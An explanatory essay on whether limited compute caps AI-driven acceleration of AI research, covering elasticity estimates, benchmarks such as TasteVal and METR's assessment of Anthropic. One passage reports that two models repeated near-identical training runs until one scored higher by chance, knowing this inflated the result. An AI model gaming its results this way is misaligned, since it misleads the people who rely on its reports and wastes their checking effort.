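A time series of output, inputs and marginal products cannot identify the elasticity σ by itself. Three economists proved this in 1978, as Oberfield and Raval (2021) explain in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, a study of American manufacturing. To estimate σ, a researcher also needs price changes that are independent of any shift in technology toward one input or the other.

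Compute became cheaper in the same years that researchers found that larger models work better. AI companies would have wanted more compute per employee even at constant prices, so a regression that attributes the whole increase to lower prices will overstate σ in the raw-compute version.

Whitfill and Wu also worry that researchers may become more productive, earn more, and use more compute at the same time. To address this, they used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects what AI companies have to pay researchers but should not otherwise affect how much compute the companies use. The estimates barely changed. But local wages also tend to rise over time, and the regressions do not control for the year, so the instrument does not remove the effect of a technology that needed steadily more compute.

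They also reran both versions on different samples and with different prices:

| Test | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The near-frontier column is always close to zero or below it, but the raw-compute column is less stable. Its estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it cannot rule out complements. With adjusted compute prices, σ falls below 1, to 0.89. This makes little practical difference, because with equal weights the ceiling is still more than 300 times today's research effort.

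### Objections to the draft

Another reader questioned whether AI companies minimize costs. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5 and doubling its chips by only 1.18, although the company spent far more on compute than on researchers. Under Cobb-Douglas, a cost-minimizing company would spend more on the input whose doubling raises output more, and by the reader's numbers the mismatch between spending and returns was about ninefold. Whitfill and Wu answered with OpenAI's reported spending on salaries and research compute, which would reduce the mismatch to about 3.5-fold. They accepted the general point. Hiring very fast is expensive and large chip orders may get discounts, so costs may not rise in proportion to quantities, which would bias σ.

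Davidson pointed out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for thinking. Whitfill and Wu accepted this for the raw-compute version. They found that if efficiency improves faster in one than the other and the inputs are complements, the slower improvement limits growth. If returns to research are high enough in both, growth explodes whatever the value of σ, which one of them called a change of mind. Davidson's point also meant that their equation had understated how cheap compute had become. In the near-frontier version the efficiency gains cancel out, but a company can still free up compute for experiments if it stops enlarging its frontier models for a while and trains models of the same capability with less and less compute.

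Whitfill and Wu also agreed that they had treated all labor as identical, so their σ cannot describe smarter or faster researchers. They added that σ may change. If it starts above 1 and later falls below 1, progress would accelerate for some time and then fade.

Compute grew much faster than staff over the sample, so companies were learning to use more compute per person. An AI research loop on a fixed stock of chips would instead reduce the amount of compute per researcher. This difference may be the largest gap between the data and the question, and none of the points above address it.

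### How far the inputs have already diverged

A reader of Davidson's essay tried to bound σ without a regression. Companies are spending a growing share of their budgets on chips, even though compute for AI experiments has grown roughly 100-million-fold since 2012, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If compute and labor were strong complements, labor would by now be so scarce that more compute would be nearly worthless, and the share spent on chips would be shrinking.

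Davidson found this argument persuasive against a low σ for raw compute, and moved further toward values of ρ above −0.2. The argument is weaker against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed much less. Davidson estimated that labor has grown perhaps a hundredfold over a decade, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. If ρ = −0.4 and labor and experiments start with equal weights, then after labor grows tenfold relative to experiments, 1% more labor still adds 0.28% to research effort. A company in that position would complain about a shortage of compute but keep hiring, which is roughly what AI companies do.

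The same reader offered a thought experiment that counts against both versions. In it, a company has OpenAI's chips, but its employees think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would probably progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. It would then be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better researchers to stop exactly at OpenAI's current level. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one. A defender can reply that the slow company would leave chips idle for lack of people to use them, whereas OpenAI is clearly past that point because its researchers ask for more compute.

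### Borrowed numbers from factories and offices

Epoch AI's researchers took their value of 0.7 from a 2014 version of Oberfield and Raval's work. The published range for American manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7, so they used the most optimistic value. Models of economic growth often use similar values, between 0.5 and 0.67.

Oberfield and Raval reached their range in two steps. First they compared factories in places with high and low wages, using local climate and labor demand to isolate wage differences unrelated to the factories' technology. This gave an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within a single plant. Then they added the effect of competition. When wages rise, factories that rely on machines can undercut those that rely on workers and take some of their customers, so the sector shifts toward machines even if no plant changes how it works. This shift accounts for about a third of the total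 substitution.

It is unclear which of these levels matches an AI company. A single line of research may resemble a single plant, since nobody can test a new way of training large models without training some. The company as a whole can move people toward lines of research that need little compute, much as customers move between factories. Davidson expects companies to do this when labor becomes abundant. Oberfield and Raval's work gives this some support, since they find that allowing for new technology puts the elasticity between their estimate and 1, but it gives no reason to expect a value above 1.

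Economists disagree about whether even ordinary capital and labor are complements. Davidson cites a range that corresponds to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87, but Oberfield and Raval list several higher estimates, including 1.25 from Karabarbounis and Neiman and 1.3 to 1.6 from Piketty.

Factory machines may also be the wrong kind of capital to compare with research compute. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian (2026) separates information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital, and finds that computers and intellectual property together are substitutes for labor, while traditional capital is a complement. Research compute is information technology, so this seems to favor a σ above 1, though less strongly than it would if research compute had the same role as most information technology. Computers and software in the wider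 economy often do what employees used to do, as does the compute that runs automated researchers in an AI company. Research compute is used to test whether ideas work, which makes it more like a laboratory instrument.

The analogy with manufacturing is therefore good enough to make a low σ plausible, and too loose to support any particular value.

### What Anthropic's code output implies

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated σ, the elasticity between coding and other research work, in a personal analysis that some colleagues disagree with. He used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. He assumed that researchers once spent half their time coding, that AI speeds up only the coding, and that people divide their time sensibly.

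When coding and other work are strong complements, a researcher who codes faster soon has all the code that the rest of the work can use, and spends the saved time elsewhere. In the extreme case of σ = 0, the two have to grow in step. Even if coding took no time at all, a researcher could only double the other work, so code output could at most double. An eightfold increase rules this case out. For higher values of σ, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become and how much of the day it must still take up:

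| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Overall speed-up of a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

Kwa finds it reasonable to believe that coding became less than 23 times faster and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it. These two beliefs imply that σ is at least 0.5. The last column is serial labor acceleration, the factor by which employees without AI would have to work faster to match what they achieve with it. This factor hardly depends on σ, because a higher σ goes with a smaller speed-up in coding, and the two effects almost cancel when output increases eightfold.

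The main doubt is whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the figure is 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate, the real increase at Anthropic would be 4.4-fold. Kwa's formula, with the same 17% limit on coding time, then allows σ to be as low as about 0.4. Researchers may also be generating code that they would not have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because they enjoy it. If AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate of the overall speed-up falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

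This calculation does not include compute, so the lower bound of 0.5 describes the elasticity between coding and other work, not between labor and compute. To estimate how much research speeds up when researchers work faster, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes that the elasticity between labor and compute is exactly 1.

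### Trials that could measure it

Even a σ of 1 might be too low for a software intelligence explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. Under Cobb-Douglas, this cuts the effective returns to research to a third of their original value. After this correction, their central estimates of r all fall below the threshold of 1, although the uncertainties are wide. They doubt that more statistical analysis of messy historical data will help much, and propose randomly assigning researchers compute budgets of different sizes and measuring how much software progress each group makes.

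Such trials were still only a proposal in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 estimates inconclusive and offered no new value for σ. They would like AI companies to randomly vary how much labor and compute research teams get. Because that is expensive, they suggest using AI labor instead of human labor or, cheaper still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

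The survey would need implausibly precise answers to distinguish between plausible values of σ. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 41% if σ is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5. A trial with AI labor could distinguish these values more easily because it could multiply labor a thousandfold, and at that scale the predicted increases are far apart.

METR (2026) has started comparing what people and AI agents achieve for a given budget in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The budget includes human labor, AI tokens and experiment compute. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. These figures do not give a value for σ, but a trial designed to estimate it could use the same accounting while varying the compute budget.

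A contest on a small model still leaves out the near-frontier experiments, where the two estimates differ. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an improvement works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organizations have.

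## Whether better-chosen and smaller experiments can save compute

An automated researcher with a fixed stock of chips can try to learn more from each hour of machine time by choosing better ideas to test, stopping bad runs early, making fewer coding mistakes, speeding up its code, or testing ideas on smaller models. To see how much each of these could help, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of research compute a month and each test takes 10 units, so it runs 100 tests. Bugs ruin 20 of them, and 5% of the other 80 lead to an improvement, for a total of four improvements a month.

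| Change | Improvements per month | Most this change could bring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| No bugs | 5 | 5 |
| Twice as many of the tested ideas work | 8 | 80 |
| Unsuccessful tests stop a third of the way through | 11 | 100 |
| Code runs twice as fast | 8 | depends on the chips' peak speed |
| Tests are a tenth of the size | 40 | no fixed limit |

Avoiding bugs, choosing better ideas and stopping tests early all save compute that the laboratory now wastes. Even together, they cannot produce more than 100 improvements, because at that point every unit of compute goes to a sound test of an idea that works. Smaller tests could raise that limit, but only if they give the same results as large ones. AI companies rarely publish figures like these, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks.

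### Choosing what to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments when another system writes the code. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then runs it on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, and reports the results. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training data, training small language models and fine-tuning existing ones. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, also worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The study compares the models with the best human attempt at each task.

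If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3. In the invented budget, that would raise the yield from four improvements a month to about nine. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

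The quality of the final results has improved more steadily. Relative to the expert's final score, it has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved most in how quickly they reach a level that a good human expert also reaches.

The tasks also give quick, clear feedback, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the human experts never attempted the harder version. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any one-off gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated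 an experiment with a different random seed. A laboratory that mistakes noise for an improvement and builds on it will eventually spend compute discovering the mistake.

TasteVal gives each model a problem to work on, so it doesn't test how well models choose problems, where a bad decision can waste far more than one experiment. Skill at choosing problems is hard to grade. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that other human researchers agree with its answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

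### Finding new methods

Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts, and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent any either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known ones and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent a new component.

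*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with 75 times as much compute. Epoch AI gave 3,000 chip-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared at similar elapsed times. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

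Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate the result. The repeats used compute, and people then had to check the claims. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments, which suggests that a researcher who knows which idea to test can still waste compute by testing it badly.

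This comparison holds the models to a high standard, because SDPO is one of the human ideas that worked, and many human teams with 3,000 chip-hours would also have found nothing comparable. Still, the AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result in its own autonomous research runs, where every winning method resembled existing ones. Current models seem better at saving compute on familiar kinds of improvement than at finding unfamiliar ones.

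### Thinking more and running less

A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 past experiments, along with the scores of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked them to predict the next score. On their scale, always guessing the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and randomness in training and scoring makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The models have closed about half of that gap. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. That would save a lot of compute on routine experiments, but a laboratory most needs to run the experiments whose results it can't predict.

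Extra thinking can also replace some experiments. In one variant of TasteVal, Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions and set conditions for stopping a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experiments, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain, and total cost rose by 53%. The extra thinking wasn't worth its cost for such small experiments, because the chip time in a full attempt costs only about $100 and the thinking would save about a quarter of that. Saving a quarter of the cost of a million-dollar experiment would pay for far more thinking.

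Models still seem to make little use of early stopping to save compute. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea midway and usually canceled a run only because of a bug. The human experts typically changed one thing at a time. However, a strict stopping rule can cut off ideas that start slowly and later overtake the alternatives.

### Faster code

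Faster code is the safest of these savings because it changes only the experiment's running time. Individual gains can be small. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu credit discoveries by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, with cutting the training time of language models by 1%. Newer models make this kind of work quicker. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with the help of either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This saves labor, but it saves compute only as long as the script can still be made faster.

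A program that already uses 25% of a chip's peak speed can become at most four times faster unless the calculation itself changes. Faster training code also speeds up the frontier run, so a company that uses the saved compute to train a larger frontier model can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

### Predicting large models from small ones

Testing on smaller models avoids this problem. In the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the extrapolation factor x is how many times as many useful experiments a company gets from its research compute by running small ones instead of full-size ones.

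A large but constant x does not raise the limit, because today's rate of progress already reflects researchers' ability to extrapolate. With a fixed number of chips, a million automated researchers who extrapolate no better than people would share the same number of useful experiments that people can run today. For example, at ρ = −0.2 with equal weights on labor and experiments, the limit is 32 times today's research effort, whether x is 10 or 1,000.

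A tenfold rise in x would raise that ceiling to 320 times today's effort. Better choice of experiments and early stopping work in the same way, since they too increase the number of useful experiments per chip. But a one-time rise in x lifts the ceiling without removing it. For growth to be explosive when labor and experiments are complements, x has to keep rising as algorithms improve, by more than 1/r percent for every 1% of improvement, where r is the returns to research. Central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubled, x would have to grow by more than 78% if r is 1.2, or by more than 44% if r is 1.9.

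#### A failed extrapolation

The history of scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data, shows how extrapolation can fail. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used these formulas to recommend spending most additional training compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) calculates that models trained under the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested. It finds a difference only in larger runs, and estimates that at 2023 compute levels the switch to Chinchilla scaling made training 3.7 times as efficient.

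Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the test models. They also found problems unrelated to the number of chips, such as not counting some of the models' parameters and using a fixed-length warm-up period. A more careful researcher could have made a better prediction from the same compute. This supports the idea that automated researchers could raise x, though it doesn't show that they could keep raising it.

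### Gains that appear only in large runs

Some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their benefit grows with the size of the training run. Small tests understate these improvements, which makes extrapolation harder. The main evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

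Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern components one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most removals raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The components' benefits also overlapped. Together they cut compute by a factor of 7.9 relative to an older design, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their individual gains. Improvements that the team did not test might save up to another factor of ten, so the team could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

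They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the gap at 2017 compute levels was about 77-fold. Extending these trends to 2023 gives a total improvement of 3,360-fold. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling for the factor of 3.7, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) attributed only about 20% of the gains to the transformer, but warned that this might be too low.

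If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like steady algorithmic progress came from using the same few inventions at ever larger scale. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth, so historical estimates of r would be too high for that case.

In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. Their examples of breakthroughs that help only at large scale are the transformer and mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each token. Gundlach and colleagues instead treat mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale, so it is unsettled which algorithms depend on scale. Tillman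 also doubts one estimate of how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. The estimate rests on Chinchilla scaling and implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Davidson is less worried about other possible obstacles, such as a shortage of data. Tillman and Davidson also argue for publishing the data that would settle these questions, which AI companies now hold.

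The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues also partly answer this argument. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, yet they could see the transformer's advantage growing with scale. Although one small test understates the benefit of an algorithm that improves with scale, a series of small tests at different sizes can reveal the trend. Most of the other changes since 2017 had benefits that hardly varied with scale, so small tests would have measured them accurately too.

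The difficulty is that such a trend has to be extrapolated a long way. The fitted curves start at 10^16 operations, about a two-billionth of the 2 × 10^25 operations that 10,000 chips might perform in a 90-day training run. Gundlach and colleagues also knew in advance which design had won. The 88% figure depends on the same kind of long extrapolation, and it covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from methods such as SDPO.

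### Laboratories with fewer chips

AI companies with little compute offer a rough natural experiment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet the best Chinese models stay close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, so a company that spends a tenth as much is roughly 20 months behind in compute. The much shorter lag in capability looks like evidence that compute is not a tight limit.

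Copying undermines that inference. A company that learns which of a rival's ideas worked can skip the failed experiments that led to them. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Companies with less compute can also train on the outputs of stronger models (often called distillation), as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing with Claude. Epoch AI considers the evidence patchy but suggests that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold. An AI research loop at the frontier could not save compute in these ways, because it would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

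Although they copy methods, MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. DeepSeek has developed influential methods of its own under a tight compute budget, which fits the idea that scarcity pushes researchers toward efficiency. But most of the major advances, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. Those companies also pay better, and early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, so their advances reflect talent as well as compute.

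Losing compute would be a more direct test than having little of it. The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centers. That would be a severe slowdown but not a standstill. However, this is only a forecast, and Moonshot would lose training compute as well as research compute, so it would be unclear which shortage caused a delay. Also, none of these companies has a thousand times as many researchers as its rivals, which is the situation automation would create.

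### Waiting for results

Saving compute does not always save time. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, ten rounds of week-long runs take ten weeks, however many automated researchers there are. TasteVal measures efficiency in this sequential setting, because each attempt runs one experiment at a time on one chip. A multiplier of 2 means that a model reaches the same score in half the time on the same chip. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that it does not mean reaching that score in the same time with half the chips.

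Better researchers can need fewer rounds of experiments by learning more from each one, and smaller experiments can shorten each round. The final training run is harder to shorten. In an invented example, a company spends nine months on research and three months training each new model. If automated researchers finish the research ten times faster, the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9, so models arrive about three times as often. Even if the research took no time, training would still take three months, so models would arrive only four times as often.

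A company could cut its final training run from three months to six weeks, but on the same chips this would halve the training compute. The new model would match one trained for three months only if algorithms had become twice as efficient in the meantime. Algorithms that work better at larger scale would also lose some of their advantage in the smaller run.

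## What the speed-up inside AI companies shows about compute

Studying an AI company that uses AI throughout its own research is a more direct test than a benchmark or a comparison with factories. If a shortage of chips already kept the feedback loop at its old pace, such a company would not be speeding up. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It is less clear how much of it came from AI rather than from chips that Anthropic may have added to its research at the same time.

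### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

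METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

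The evidence for a speed-up depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared could explain the public models' scores, with no other change of pace. One good idea or one unusually large model could produce such a jump. Scores from internal models make this explanation much harder to defend, and recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

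Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

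Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact non-public information, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging the role of compute. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is mainly benchmark scores, and Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on those benchmarks.

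METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so METR mostly measured AI's effect on human researchers rather than the output of automated ones.

### What METR concluded about compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs kept growing, which produced part of the progress, but this was also true before October 2025. METR's conclusion does not cover research compute, which could have grown faster than before.

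METR forecast no significant bottlenecks in experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's essay on the assessment. Mowshowitz reports METR's broader conclusion that it observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports much the same. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

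The forecast could mean that Anthropic's researchers can do without more chips, or that they expect to get them. Barlark's quotations from METR's interviews suggest the second. One researcher no longer felt held back by code, only by ideas and compute. Another described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked. Testing ten ideas instead of one takes more machine time unless each test gets smaller. A company can be short of compute today and still expect no bottleneck, as long as more chips keep arriving.

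METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would not have shown whether experiments were taking a growing share of compute, and the split that Anthropic published in September does not show this either.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

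To get from the speed of a company's researchers to the speed of its progress, most people in this debate use Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb for combining labor and compute. Greenblatt published it in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about a survey at Anthropic:

speed of software progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

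Both inputs are multiples of what they would otherwise have been. Since the exponents add up to 1, a company whose employees all worked four times faster and had four times the research compute would make software progress four times faster. The formula leaves out diminishing returns, so it describes the speed at one moment and not over a year.

If only the employees speed up, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not make any larger. Overall progress is then

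2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible, with compute taking the rest. The choice matters a great deal:

| Exponent on labor | Software progress with 4× labor | Overall progress with 4× labor | Labor acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7× |
| 0.55 | 2.15× | 1.75× | 5.3× |
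| 0.3 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 21× |

In its report on Mythos Preview, the model in the essay's title, Anthropic observed an uplift of about fourfold and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40-fold. The formula gives that result only if labor's exponent is about 0.25, slightly below Greenblatt's plausible range. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's survey had mostly captured employees' impressions, so the fourfold figure might not correspond to a fourfold serial labor acceleration.

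People can mean different things by a fourfold speed-up. The most demanding meaning is serial labor acceleration, in which employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many similar people helps much less, because they have to coordinate. People also often ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That figure can be very large if much of the work was only worth doing because it took so little effort with AI.

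Greenblatt guessed in April that serial labor was about 1.55 times as fast, which by the formula makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate was well above that range, so either researchers had sped up much more than Greenblatt thought, or something else had also changed.

### The case for a tenfold labor acceleration

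Cotra (2026) takes the first view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra reasons that if better software alone has doubled the pace of overall progress, the pace of software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times its old speed. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

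Cotra then assumes that labor and research compute matter about equally, which puts an exponent of one half on labor. Labor acceleration must therefore be the square of software acceleration, or a factor of 4 to 9. That is enough to reach the new speed but not to sustain it. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to supply a growing share of the effort. Cotra estimates that after several months the labor acceleration must be around tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

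In the growth model with returns to research, r, the required labor acceleration rises quickly. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, r is 1.5 and working in parallel carries no penalty. After four months at 2.5 times the old speed, algorithms are 1.7 times better than they would have been on the old trend, and each further percentage gain takes 1.4 times as much effort. If compute has stayed on its old trend, the required labor acceleration has risen from about 6 to 13, and after a full year it is about 56.

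Nobody at Anthropic reports a figure near 56. Cotra cites informal staff reports of about 12, close to the estimate of ten. The agreement only weakly supports that estimate, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026) describes an earlier METR experiment in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Tools have improved a lot since then, but employees' estimates may still be too high.

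The gap between 12 and 56 may only mean that AI began to drive the acceleration recently, which would fit METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. Alternatively, research compute may have risen above its old trend too, in which case labor would not have needed to accelerate so much.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

Tadepalli argued on November 28 that it probably did rise. Faster researchers produce more ideas worth testing, which makes research compute more valuable to the company. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold labor acceleration makes an additional chip about 2.1 times as useful for research. A company that could get chips at a constant cost would keep adding them until the value of one more chip fell back to its cost, which happens when research compute has also grown fourfold.

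Software progress would then be four times as fast, or two doublings. By the formula, 55% of this increase comes from labor and 45% from compute. METR estimates that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. According to Barlark, applying the split to that estimate attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% unexplained. Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this formula.

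The main weakness, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the constant cost. Additional research compute has to come from new purchases or from chips that now train models and serve customers, and each further chip probably costs the company more than the last. It would then add less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Greenblatt's formula gives these results for a fourfold labor acceleration:

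| Cost of one more chip each time research compute doubles | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the combined credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4× | 55% |
| 1.5 times as high | 2.0× | 72% |
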